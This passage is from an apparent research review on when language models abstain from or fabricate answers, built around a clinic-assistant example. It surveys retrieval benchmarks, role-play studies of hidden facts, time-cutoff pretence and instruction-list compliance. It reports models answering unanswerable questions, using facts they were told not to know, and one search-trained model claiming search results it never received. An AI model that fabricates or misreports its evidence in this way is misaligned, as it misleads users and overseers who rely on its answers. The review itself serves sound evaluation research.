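The differences are very large, but they don't show that negative evidence caused the abstentions, because the researchers didn't choose which questions received it. Articles often describe a mystery as unsolved or a creature as mythical, but none point out that the question "When is the doctor in?" doesn't name a doctor. Even without search, models abstain more often on mysteries than on underspecified questions. The model also writes its own queries, so if it is already inclined to treat Atlantis as a myth, it may search for "is Atlantis real?" and retrieve passages that support that view.

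The labels add to the uncertainty. Xie and colleagues describe positive passages as supporting a misleading answer, but they asked GPT-4o-mini only whether a passage gave a reason to abstain. An irrelevant passage would therefore count as positive. The number of questions in each group is also unclear. The paper describes one column as the percentage of queries in each group, but the column adds up to 200%. Its values of about 33% and 67% suggest that it gives the share of passages that were negative, such as one or two out of three. The top and bottom rows could each be based on few questions, because only 13% to 22% of the passages retrieved for unanswerable questions were negative overall.

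In a second test, a true experiment, Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write ten short encyclopedia-style documents for every question, explaining why the information was unavailable, and added them to the index. Average abstention recall rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%. They suggest that the documents ranked too low to be retrieved often, or that other passages outnumbered them. The instruction to GPT-4o-mini not to quote any part of the question may also have contributed, since it would make the documents less likely to match the question.

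Neither the large effect in the first test nor the small effect in the second shows how well putting "no parking prices" in the system prompt would work. In the first test, the questions that came with negative evidence may have been easier to recognise as unanswerable. In the second, the model may rarely have seen the added documents, and those it saw gave general reasons such as privacy restrictions or outdated sources. By contrast, a statement in the system prompt reaches the model every time, names the missing fact and comes from the developer.

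### Prompting a model that can search

Xie and colleagues also tried three prompt methods on the same six models. The first added an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. The second added five worked examples to that instruction, including one that declined to name the capital of the moon. The third had the model classify the question as answerable or not before it tried to answer.

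| Added | Abstention recall | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.2% | 71.4% |
| Ten negative documents per question | 53.8% | 70.9% |
| Cue | 60.2% | 69.9% |
| Cue and examples | 63.4% | 69.6% |
| Separate check | 61.5% | 69.9% |

The three methods raised abstention recall by an average of 11.5 points and lowered accuracy by about 1.6. The gain is several times larger than the loss that search had caused in these models, so the prompt mattered more for them than whether they searched.

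No method was best for every model. The cue alone raised Qwen3-235B's abstention recall from 52.5% to 68.8%, but adding the examples lowered it to 59.9%. For GPT-4o-mini, recall was 53.2% with the cue alone, and adding the examples raised it to 67.1%. The cue's effect on accuracy also varied. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 71.3% to 65.8%, while Qwen3-235B's rose slightly.

### Relevant passages that lack the answer

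The questions in that study were faulty. The clinic's parking question is reasonable, but the documents don't answer it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers this case by defining context as sufficient for a question if someone could give a plausible answer using only the information in it. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a system can apply the definition before anyone knows the correct answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency correctly on 93% of 115 difficult, human-labelled examples.

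Models abstained less often when given retrieved documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 19%. Part of this drop is desirable, because the documents made many of the questions answerable. But the models still gave many wrong answers when the context was insufficient. Chen and colleagues cite another result from the same work, in which the rate of wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no context to 66.1% with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues suggest that any related text may make a model more confident.

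However, a system that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would lose many correct answers. Models answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context correctly, sometimes because they had learned the fact in training and sometimes because a passage supplied one missing step. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency rating with the model's confidence and had the system abstain when the combined score was low. For the same number of questions answered, this raised the share of correct answers by up to about 10 percentage points over confidence alone, but it made no difference on some question sets.

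Chen and colleagues repeated the basic test in 2026 on twelve open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They told each model to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. In one example, the question is when the director of *Parasite* was born, and the passages name the director and mention an award but give no birth date. The models still answered between 40% and 99% of such questions. Qwen3-32B answered 49%, and wrongly declined 12% of the questions whose answers were in the documents. Telling small models to abstain therefore does not reliably stop them from answering when the passages are on the right topic but lack the answer.

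Several documents are harder to judge than one. Muhamed and colleagues built RefusalBench from questions that leading models could answer. They counted a refusal as correct only if the model gave the right code for the fault. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest with one document, at 73.0%. On a separate set of questions with several documents, it scored 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, at 47.4%.

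Models identified missing information more easily than any other fault, which is encouraging for questions like the one about parking. But they also used the missing-information code as a default. It made up a quarter of all replies in the one-document test, and models often applied it to ambiguous questions and to questions that asked for more detail than the text gave. This habit probably explains some of the high score for missing information. The models tested were from 2025. Letting Claude 4 Sonnet reason for longer improved its refusals by less than one point.

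### Questions with several steps

The most direct test of search on newer models is *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a set of 889 questions that hide the fault inside a chain of facts. One asks for the official language of the country that will host the 2050 edition of a sports competition, described only as the one Eritrea first entered in Sydney. A model can work out that this is the Olympics, but nobody knows the 2050 host.

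The researchers tested ten models from 2026 with reasoning switched off and gave them no instruction about abstaining. A model succeeded only if it declined, corrected the question or asked for clarification for the right reason. With search enabled, a model could search up to eight times, but if it used all eight searches, it had no further chance to answer. The table shows results for five of the models, without and with search.

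| Model | Declined for the right reason | Answered the faulty question | Used all its searches without replying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41% → 43% | 53% → 51% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% → 27% | 47% → 47% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29% → 25% | 69% → 73% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32% → 17% | 64% → 35% | 47% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25% → 14% | 75% → 36% | 50% |

Search lowered the success rate for nine of the ten models. Depending on the model, it overturned 20% to 67% of the correct refusals given without search, and corrected only 4% to 17% of the failures.

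However, this doesn't mean that search caused more fabrication. Only two models answered a larger share of the faulty questions with search, GPT-5.4 by 4 points and one of the Qwen models by half a point. The others answered a smaller share, often much smaller, because many attempts ended with no reply. A clinic's assistant would have to tell the patient something at that point, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would admit that it didn't know or make something up.

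*HopRefusalBench* also recorded when a retrieved passage first exposed the fault in a question. In 16% to 42% of the cases where a passage did so, the model went on searching and then answered anyway. One question assumed that Isaac Newton had recorded a number-one pop hit. GPT-5.4's first search returned enough to reveal the mistake, but the model eventually answered with the release date of "Magic" by Olivia Newton-John. Some of these percentages rest on few cases, as few as 16 for one model. Still, they show that a document can contradict a question's premise without stopping the model from answering.

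Success with search also depended on the kind of fault, ranging from 17% to 59% for false premises, 11% to 27% for unknown answers, and 1% to 12% for underspecified questions. A passage can directly contradict a false premise, but few passages state that something is unknown. When models declined to answer, they gave the right reason at least 85% of the time. As in the experiments by Gu and colleagues, much of the difficulty was in acting on a fault rather than explaining it.

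### A search tool that reports a miss

A developer can have the search tool report that it found nothing useful, rather than rely on the index to contain negative evidence. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested this in *Search Engines Never Say No*, using 557 questions and an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. They ran every question twice, once with the full index and once after removing the articles that answer it and any other passage containing the answer. On the second run, the tool returned either its usual top passages or a message in their place. The message began "No reliable results were found for this query" and added that the index might not contain the information. A longer version also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown".

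The table shows how often models abstained when the answer was not in the index, averaged over the two sets of questions. In the second column, the search tool worked normally, but the system prompt told the model to answer "unknown" if it lacked supporting evidence.

| Model | Usual passages | Usual passages and prompt | Message | Message with suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 19% | 94% | 97% |
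| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% | 6% |

For the first three models, the message worked far better than the instruction in the system prompt, partly because the message replaced the passages. Across all the models tested, 65% of the wrong answers given with the usual passages copied words from an irrelevant one. For Qwen3-8B and Haiku 4.5 together, abstention rose from 21% to 70% when the tool returned an empty list. Adding the explanation raised it to 76%, and adding the suggested reply raised it to 89%. When the tool returned its usual passages with a warning of low confidence above them, abstention reached only 24%. A mild caution next to plausible text had almost no effect, which may also help explain why a few negative documents among many others did so little.

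Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory despite the message, which described only the index and not what the models had learned in training. They were right on 39% of the questions even though the index lacked the answer, so many of their answers were not fabrications. About 43% of their replies were wrong or hedged, though the scoring method probably overstates errors. The instruction in the system prompt asked for supporting evidence, and both models followed it more often than the message, but still in a minority of cases.

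Another model, Search-R1, learned to search through training that rewarded only correct answers. It abstained less than 1% of the time after the message. In 72% of its wrong attempts, it reported a search result it had never received.

In this experiment, the tool could identify every unanswerable question because the researchers had removed the answers from the index. A real tool has to detect a miss on its own. A simple detector based on search scores reported a miss on only 16% of the unanswerable questions in one set and 37% in the other. A language model acting as judge caught 61% and 71%, but also rejected the results for 28% and 36% of the answerable questions. Chandradevan and colleagues conclude that the detector is the limiting factor for models that obey the message.

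Chen and colleagues developed a detector that may do better. It checks whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any of them gives an answer, and whether a small model rates them sufficient together. Given one sufficient and one insufficient set of passages, it scored the sufficient set higher 84% of the time, compared with 78% for a leading model queried online and 50% for chance. It would still get many individual cases wrong.

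### Using retrieval and a list of gaps together

A list of gaps doesn't need a detector, because a person has already established that the facts are missing. The clinic's developer can ask reception whether a parking price exists, whereas a search that finds no price doesn't show that there isn't one. Each entry also applies to the whole collection, not just the three passages in the model's context. But retrieval can supply the facts themselves, pick up changes as soon as somebody updates the index, and answer questions the developer never thought of.

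None of these studies tested retrieval together with a list of real gaps, but their results suggest how to combine them. The few gaps that patients ask about most belong in the system prompt, which the model receives whatever the search returns. The developer can write the rest into the documents. A page headed "What does parking cost?" with the text "We have no parking prices on record; please ring reception" uses the patient's words, so it should rank much higher than the synthetic documents that Xie and colleagues added, and replace a less relevant passage.

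For gaps that nobody has listed, the search tool can report a miss and suggest a reply, such as "I couldn't find that in our records". It should then leave out the weak passages rather than return them with a warning. Real detectors also reject good results, so the developer would have to test how many correct answers are lost this way.

A list can also become wrong when the index improves. If the clinic adds a notice with parking prices but leaves "no parking prices" in the system prompt, the model will receive two contradictory statements. Whoever adds a document to the index should check it against the list.

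## Do models respect a stated limit when they can see or remember the answer?

Suppose the clinic's records include a staff note saying that Dr. Osei is leaving in March. The developer keeps the note in the context but marks it "not known to the assistant". If a patient then asks whether to book with Dr. Osei for April, the model has to pretend it doesn't know about the departure in order to follow the developer's label.

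The forbidden fact can be in the context, like this note, or in what the model learned in training, like the fact that paracetamol is acetaminophen. Researchers have tested both cases, mostly by having models play characters or pretend that it is an earlier year.

### Facts the model can see

Some video games use language models to voice characters. The game gives the model a description of the whole scene, including things the character can't see or hear, and a record of what the character can perceive. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) tested whether models keep to that record. Psychologists use the term "curse of knowledge" for the difficulty of setting aside what you know when you reason about someone who knows less.

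In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. A character who doesn't know Spanish overhears them, and a companion asks what they said. The model understands Spanish, but the character should admit that they didn't understand the conversation.

A reply that mentions a warehouse could still be a lucky guess. Zhang therefore gave each of 480 scenes a twin that differed only in the hidden object and place, and calculated

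net use = share of replies naming the scene's own fact − share naming the twin's fact.

A guess is equally likely to match either one, so guesses cancel out. Net use is 100 points if every reply uses the hidden fact and 0 if the fact makes no difference.

Zhang ran 288 of the scenes on 11 open models with up to 40 billion parameters. Net use was 66.7 points when only a list of the character's languages showed that the character could not understand the speech, and 72.2 points when the speech was in English but flagged as inaudible. Every model scored above 45 in both conditions.

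Most of the models read the limit correctly. In separate calls, Zhang asked them whether the character could hear or understand the speech. For foreign speech, ten of the 11 answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes. Net use across the correctly answered scenes was still 68.4 points. For inaudible speech, two models often misread the flag, which explains part of their score. In one reply, the character said it did not understand a word of a conversation, then added, "Something about the parking lot, though."

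The wording of the limit made a large difference, as the table shows. Some of the figures follow from the differences that Zhang reports.

| How the context stated the limit | Net use (points) |
|---|---|
| **Foreign speech** | |
| List of the character's languages | 67 |
| Flag on the speech: not understood | 45 |
| List, plus a sentence that the character doesn't speak the language | 34 |
| **English speech out of earshot** | |
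| Flag on the speech: inaudible | 72 |
| Flag, plus a description of the scene that mentions it | 46 |

The language list works like a scope boundary, because the model has to work out that Spanish isn't on it. The flag and the sentence are closer to a listed gap. The more specific forms worked better here, which gives some support for naming gaps explicitly. But even with the sentence, six of the 11 models stayed between 39 and 69 points.

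Net use was 82 points when the companion asked what the speakers had said, and still 53 points when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it.

Zhang then tested other kinds of hidden information in 96 new scenes with invented characters. Net use was 75 points for unheard speech, 36 for foreign speech, 61 for actions the character couldn't see and 72 for other people's private messages. Four of the models also had to choose between two places to search. Changing the hidden fact to point to the first place made them choose it 49 to 63 points more often.

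Hidden information can therefore affect what a model does as well as what it says. In a related finding, *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that even when a model correctly refuses to reveal a secret in its context, its other replies carry some information about the secret. For example, the clinic's assistant might steer the patient towards another doctor without ever mentioning the note about Dr. Osei.

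### Leading models and changes of layout

Zhang ran the main tests on six proprietary models and on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open one. The table shows net use in points.

| Model | Language list | "Not understood" flag | List and sentence | "Inaudible" flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
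| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26 | 36 | 22 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71 | 43 | 21 | 78 |

Five of the six proprietary models almost always kept to the limit. When the character could understand the speech, they reported it about 99% of the time, so they weren't just being evasive. At its lowest reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did worse with the flag than with the list, so the ranking of wordings for the smaller models doesn't hold for every model. At a high setting, its net use with the list fell from 26 points to 3.

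Size alone doesn't explain the difference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did no better than the small open models when it had only the list or the "inaudible" flag. But within the Qwen3.5 family, net use with the language list rose from 14 points at 0.8 billion parameters to 83 at 9 billion.

Models that respected the limit in one prompt format didn't always do so in another. Zhang's second set of scenes used a shorter prompt and organised the scene record differently. Gemma-4-31B never used unheard speech with that prompt. When Zhang changed only the layout of the scene record to match the first set, the model's net use of unheard speech rose from 0 to 62 points, and from 0 to 96 in a repeat on new scenes. For Qwen3.8-27B, changing only the description of the character raised net use from 9 to 68 points.

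The format also affected two proprietary models. With all the changes combined, net use rose from 0 to 21 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from about 0 to 13 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The other four models stayed at or below 1 point. A clinic that reorganises its records should therefore test the assistant again, even if the statement of the limit stays the same.

General instructions and extra reasoning helped the open models only a little. Telling them that a character knows only what it could perceive and understand lowered net use by about 20 points, from more than 80, but also made characters less likely to report things they had heard and understood. Extra reasoning had almost no effect on average for foreign speech. For unheard speech, it lowered net use by 8.5 points, almost entirely because of one model.

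Zhang suggests that training on fiction is partly to blame. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader or describe something a character has missed, so a model that continues a scene from full information is repeating a pattern from its training. In support of this, models used hidden facts nearly as often when Zhang told them to write the line as the scene's author.

### Facts the model remembers

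Researchers sometimes test how well models predict events by asking about past events, because they can check the predictions immediately. The model may have learned the outcomes in training, so they tell it to act as if its knowledge ended before the event.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, using two prompts and 1,667 questions of three kinds.

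| What the model had to set aside | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A later fact | Who is the US president? (cutoff 2022: Joe Biden) | 82.5% |
| A newer meaning of a word | What does "TikTok" mean? (cutoff about 2010: the sound of a clock) | 70.0% |
| The consequence of a later event | In which year are the Tokyo Olympics? (cutoff 2018: 2020) | 19.2% |

The Olympics took place in 2021 because of the pandemic. To answer "2020", the model has to ignore the pandemic, which the question doesn't mention. Gao and colleagues conclude that models can ignore a fact when a question asks for it directly, but rarely when it affects the answer indirectly.

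The 70% success rate for word meanings is based on a lenient standard. A reply counted as a success if the cutoff moved the model's definition at all closer to the older meaning, so a largely modern definition could pass.

Reasoning models did much better on the third kind of question, which requires working out what would have followed if the later event had never happened. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 51%, compared with 14% for DeepSeek-V3 and 17% for GPT-4o.

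Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried to improve the results with two short additions to the prompt. In *Self-Recall*, the model first restates its cutoff in one sentence. In *Question-Recall*, it first writes one sentence of relevant facts and their dates, using only what it could have known by the cutoff. The researchers kept only factual and causal questions that all three models answered correctly without a cutoff. The table shows how often each model chose the correct answer to the causal questions under the cutoff.

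| Model | Cutoff only | "Let's think step by step" | Self-Recall | Self-Recall, then Question-Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39% | 33% | 53% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 25% | 65% | 66% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 61% | 68% | 70% |

Most of the improvement came from restating the cutoff. Telling GPT-4o to reason step by step halved its success rate, and Asai and colleagues suggest that this reasoning leads the model to recall events after the cutoff. The reasoning models did well, but they learned through training how to use their reasoning, whereas GPT-4o was only following an added phrase. GPT-4o's starting score is far higher than in the earlier study, but the two studies selected and scored the questions differently, so only comparisons within each study are reliable.

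Asai and colleagues then asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event. For example, a model given a cutoff of 1810 should say that the Battle of Waterloo, fought in 1815, has not occurred. The two additions raised the average success rate from 72% to 89.5%. But the correct answer was "no" at every cutoff, so a prompt that only made the model more likely to say "no" would also have raised the score.

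### Comparing pretended ignorance with the real thing

A model that could perfectly pretend not to know an outcome would do no better on questions whose outcomes it had learned than on questions whose outcomes it had never seen. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and 477 yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Of these questions, 201 were settled before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs and 276 after the latest. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023.

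Each model gave a probability *p*, and the researchers calculated its Brier score,

(*p* − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

Without the instruction, models scored much better on the older questions. The instruction removed 48% of this advantage overall, but 91% for business questions and only 33% for politics, perhaps because news about elections and wars is so widespread that models learn it more thoroughly.

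When the researchers imposed the cutoff and also asked for reasoning, about 98% to 99% of the replies did not mention later events, yet the advantage remained. It was larger for reasoning models (0.097) than for the others (0.067), even though their written reasoning mentioned later events slightly less often. In Gao and colleagues' results, by contrast, reasoning models did better. A model may be able to choose the answer that fits an earlier date and still let what it remembers influence a probability.

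One weakness of the comparison is that the older questions were settled closer to January 2023, so even a model that followed the limit perfectly might predict them better. Li and colleagues show that human forecasters found both sets about equally hard, but they knew the news at the time they made their predictions. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, found a similar pattern in four of five leading models, which did better on older questions than on newer ones. Memory of the outcomes couldn't be the cause, because all the questions were settled after the models' training data ended.

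Another of Li and colleagues' tests avoids this weakness by comparing models on the same questions. On questions settled in late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most of that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended that September, scored 0.204 (lower is better). The two scored about the same on later questions. DeepSeek's advantage may have come from background news rather than remembered outcomes, but the model had been told to ignore both.

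### Recognising a limit and keeping to it

A model can break a limit with or without recognising it. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) separated the two cases by having models play 40 real and fictional characters. For example, each model playing Shakespeare was asked in one conversation whether he knew Beth Harmon, the heroine of a television drama about chess. In another, it was asked who taught her to play, with four possible answers and the option "I cannot answer that question".

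The table shows how often six models recognised the limit and how often they kept to it. The last two columns show how often they recognised the limit but answered anyway, first for modern things such as smartphones, then for people and characters from outside the role's world.

| Model | Recognised the limit | Abstained | Recognised but answered: modern things | Recognised but answered: other people |
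|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 19% | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 45% | 5% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94% | 64% | 7% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 38% | 41% | 61% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 88% | 41% | 18% | 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 60% | 18% | 30% |

Every model broke limits it had recognised more often than limits it had missed. The two newest models were good at leaving out smartphones but often answered questions about other people. However, the prompt never stated what the character didn't know, so the results show what happens when a model has to infer a limit from a role. The prompt also told the model both to "select the correct answer" and to choose the one the character would give, so some models may have treated the questions about people as a quiz.

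To check whether the models had the facts, Han and colleagues also asked them the same questions while they played Beth Harmon herself. In the cases where a model had recognised a limit but still given the correct fact, five of the six models gave that fact again 78% to 100% of the time.

GPT-4o made a different kind of mistake. In about 570 cases, it recognised a limit on what another person knew but broke it. It chose the correct fact in only 60 of these cases and a false answer in the rest. When a model chooses a false answer instead of abstaining, it may be guessing what an ignorant character would say. A model that pretends ignorance can therefore make false statements, even about things it knows.

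When GPT-4o answered both questions in the same conversation, it abstained on 80.6% of the questions about other people, up from 10.4%. After answering that it did not know Beth Harmon, it usually declined to say who taught her. Han and colleagues warn that the model may only have been staying consistent with its previous reply. They also tested this only on questions where abstaining was right, so it isn't clear whether the method would make the model abstain on questions it should answer.

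Self-Recall works in a similar way, and so does a prompt that Zhang tested. Zhang's prompt has the model list what the character can perceive and then answer from that list. It reduced net use by about 65% and barely affected what characters said about speech they could understand. But it failed when the list was wrong, and GLM-4.7-Flash included the hidden fact in 91% of its lists for foreign speech.

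### Removing the fact instead

A developer can avoid this problem by removing the forbidden fact before the model sees it. Zhang did this by replacing each hidden event with whatever the character could still observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." Across the 11 open models, average net use of the forbidden facts fell from 61 points to zero, and characters reported permitted facts as often as before. Deleting the event also stopped the leak, but in the four models tested, characters then mentioned the observable part in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% when the event was replaced.

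The software has to do the filtering. When Zhang had the models filter the scene themselves, they often removed permitted facts as well. For example, their use of permitted private messages fell by 41 points, compared with 3 points when the software filtered the scene.

The same idea works for collections too large to fit in one prompt. In *Staying in Character*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a memory for characters from eight novels. They tagged each fact with the names of the characters who could know it because they took part in the event, observed it, belonged to an organisation that shared it, or lived in a world where it was common knowledge. A model playing a character could retrieve only the facts tagged with that character's name. For example, a model playing Inspector Lestrade couldn't retrieve a deduction that Sherlock Holmes had made when Lestrade was absent.

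Tang and colleagues tested this on 4,386 multiple-choice questions, using GPT-5-mini for every method.

| Method | Correct on facts the character could know | Declined questions about other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval from the whole book | 64% | 10% |
| BookWorld, an earlier system for playing characters | 42% | 36% |
| Filtered memory | 68% | 81% |
| The same memory without the filter | 55% | 50% |
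| The same memory with random tags | 31% | 77% |

They combined the two columns into one score, a weighted harmonic mean that is low if either column is low:

score = (2,442 + 1,944) / (2,442/*a* + 1,944/*d*),

where *a* and *d* are the rates in the two columns, and the numbers are the questions of each kind. The filtered memory scored 73.3, compared with 38.7 for BookWorld, the next best. The filter explains much of this, since removing it lowered the score to 52.6. Even with the filter, the model answered 19% of the questions it should have declined. One likely reason is that it remembers novels such as *Dracula* and *Treasure Island* from its training, which the filter can't change.

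Filters also depend on accurate labels. In one set of tests in *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) told two models to make predictions as of a past date and gave them a search tool that was supposed to return only earlier documents. The share of claims that relied on later information rose in four of six comparisons. For one model predicting athletes' pay, it rose from 8% to 18% because the search returned details of the actual contracts. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) reduced the share to between 0.1% and 2.6% with a method that also checks each claim after the model writes it.

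Knowledge stored in a model's weights is much harder to filter. One solution is to train a separate model for each date, using only text written before that date, as in *DatedGPT* (2026). This is practical for research on financial forecasting, but a clinic couldn't train a new model to remove its assistant's knowledge of paracetamol.

### When the fact is really missing

The leak rates in these studies don't predict how often a model would invent a parking price. The threshold rule predicts that stating a limit works better for missing facts than for hidden ones, because the model has a guess to doubt only when the fact is missing. None of these studies tested this by giving a model the same statement in both cases.

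Zhang's measure is also unsuitable for counting fabrications, because it cancels out guesses. A character who confidently invented a hiding place would score zero on average, the same as one who admitted ignorance. So the filter's perfect score shows that hidden facts no longer affected the replies, but not that the characters stopped making things up. Once the software has removed a fact, the model is truly ignorant of it but still has to abstain. Tang and colleagues dealt with this by also telling the model to admit when its memories didn't support an answer.

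For the same reason, GPT-6 Sol's near-perfect results show that it follows notes about what a character can perceive, but they don't show that it would decline to answer when asked for a price it has never seen.

Models' failure to act on limits they recognise probably carries over. In many cases, the reasoning models that Gu and colleagues tested also noticed that information was missing but answered anyway. Sensitivity to layout may carry over too, so a list of gaps that works in one prompt could fail in another with a different layout.

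The clinic's developer should therefore test "no parking prices" by asking about parking, and remove the note about Dr. Osei from the context. The developer can't remove what the model knows about paracetamol, but can tell it to refer questions about medicines to a pharmacist rather than pretend not to know the answer.

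## How reliably do models follow long lists and negative instructions?

Suppose the clinic's developer has listed 50 gaps in the system prompt. Nearly all the entries are negative statements, for example that the model doesn't have parking prices, Dr. Varga's schedule or the wireless password. The list helps only if the model applies the right entry when a patient asks, perhaps late in a long conversation. The experiments below tested long lists of instructions, negative instructions and long contexts, though none used a list of gaps.

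### How compliance falls as instructions multiply

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a test in which a model must write a business report that includes up to 500 given words, such as "customer" and "revenue". A program checks for each word. The model can fail by leaving a word out or by using another form of it, such as "customers". With 500 words on the list, the best of 20 models included 68% of them.

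*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews this research and describes three patterns of decline. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a certain number of words, then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, and GPT-4o declined steeply from early on. With long lists, most errors were omissions. In the clinic's case, the model would answer a question about parking as though the parking entry weren't there.

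Models have improved a great deal since then. Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, reran IFScale in spring 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year*. The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize lengthened the list until they failed.

| Model | What happened with longer lists |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Included 99% of up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip, then sometimes declined the task as impractical |
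| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Did very well up to 5,000 words, then often used up its space on reasoning and wrote little or no report |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Included about half of 5,000 words; a safety filter also blocked many prompts because of the words they contained |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Began to omit words at about 750, and omitted nearly half of 2,000 |

An instruction to include a word is easy to follow, though. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave models 10 to 160 rules for writing a short essay. Five rules were always the same. They set the length, number of paragraphs, first word and closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. The table shows how many essays followed every rule.

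| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

These results look much worse than Arize's partly because Eliav counted perfect essays, while Arize counted the share of instructions followed. If a model follows each of *n* instructions independently with probability *p*, it follows all of them with probability

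*p*ⁿ.

If a model follows each instruction 99% of the time, independently of the others, it follows all of 50 instructions about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰) and all of 500 less than 1% of the time.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models with up to 12 rules at a time and found that failures to follow different rules were nearly independent. Within each model, the correlation between breaking one rule and breaking another averaged 0.07, where 0 means no relation.

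Models follow each rule less reliably as the list grows. In Vasileva's data, the average success rate for a single rule started at 72%, and each added rule reduced it to about 92% of its previous value. Eliav's figures show a similar decline. If failures are independent, Claude Sonnet 5's scores imply that it followed each rule 99.4% of the time with 10 rules, 98.6% with 20 and 96.5% with 40.

The formula also fails for averages across different models and rules. With eight rules, Vasileva's models followed 41% of individual rules and followed all eight 5.7% of the time, but the formula gives 0.41⁸, or 0.08%. This is probably because strong models and easy rules produced most of the complete successes.

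### Why a list of gaps is easier

When a patient asks what parking costs, the model needs to follow only one of the 50 entries. If it follows each entry 99% of the time, it gets this question wrong 1% of the time. The 39% chance of failing on at least one entry would matter only if a single reply had to deal with all 50.

The clinic's risk of a fabrication depends on how many questions touch a listed gap. If the model handles each such question correctly with probability *p*, and patients ask *q* of them in a month, the chance that it handles them all correctly is *p* to the power *q*. For 100 questions and a *p* of 99%, that chance is 37%, and the model fabricates one answer on average. The length of the list affects this result only if it lowers *p*.

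In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this. They had models write documents from an outline, with rules attached to particular sections. For example, one section of an article on ice hockey had to be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. They kept the number of rules for one section fixed and added rules to the others. Each step up in the number of rules elsewhere lowered that section's score by 0.4% to 1.5% for four leading models, and by 5.5% for the small GPT-5 nano.

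Kutomanov's experiment also suggests that applying many rules at once is harder than having many available. GPT-4o mini, an older small model, had to replace words in a meaningless text according to a list of substitutions. It could handle about 37 substitutions at 95% accuracy, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing.

A leading model of late 2026 can therefore probably follow a list of fifty gaps. A clinic that uses a small or older model has more reason to keep the list short.

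### Do models process "not" correctly?

Early chat models had trouble writing negative sentences even when they could correctly answer questions about the same facts. *Say What You Mean!* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested models on everyday facts, half of them negative, such as that lions don't live in the ocean. One version of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, correctly answered "no" to 86% of yes/no questions about the negative facts. But when asked to write a sentence from keywords such as "lion", "located at" and "ocean", it included the necessary negation only 49% of the time. ChatGPT, given more examples, scored 86% on the questions and 78% on the sentences. The researchers attribute the problem partly to the training text, because people seldom write down such negative facts.

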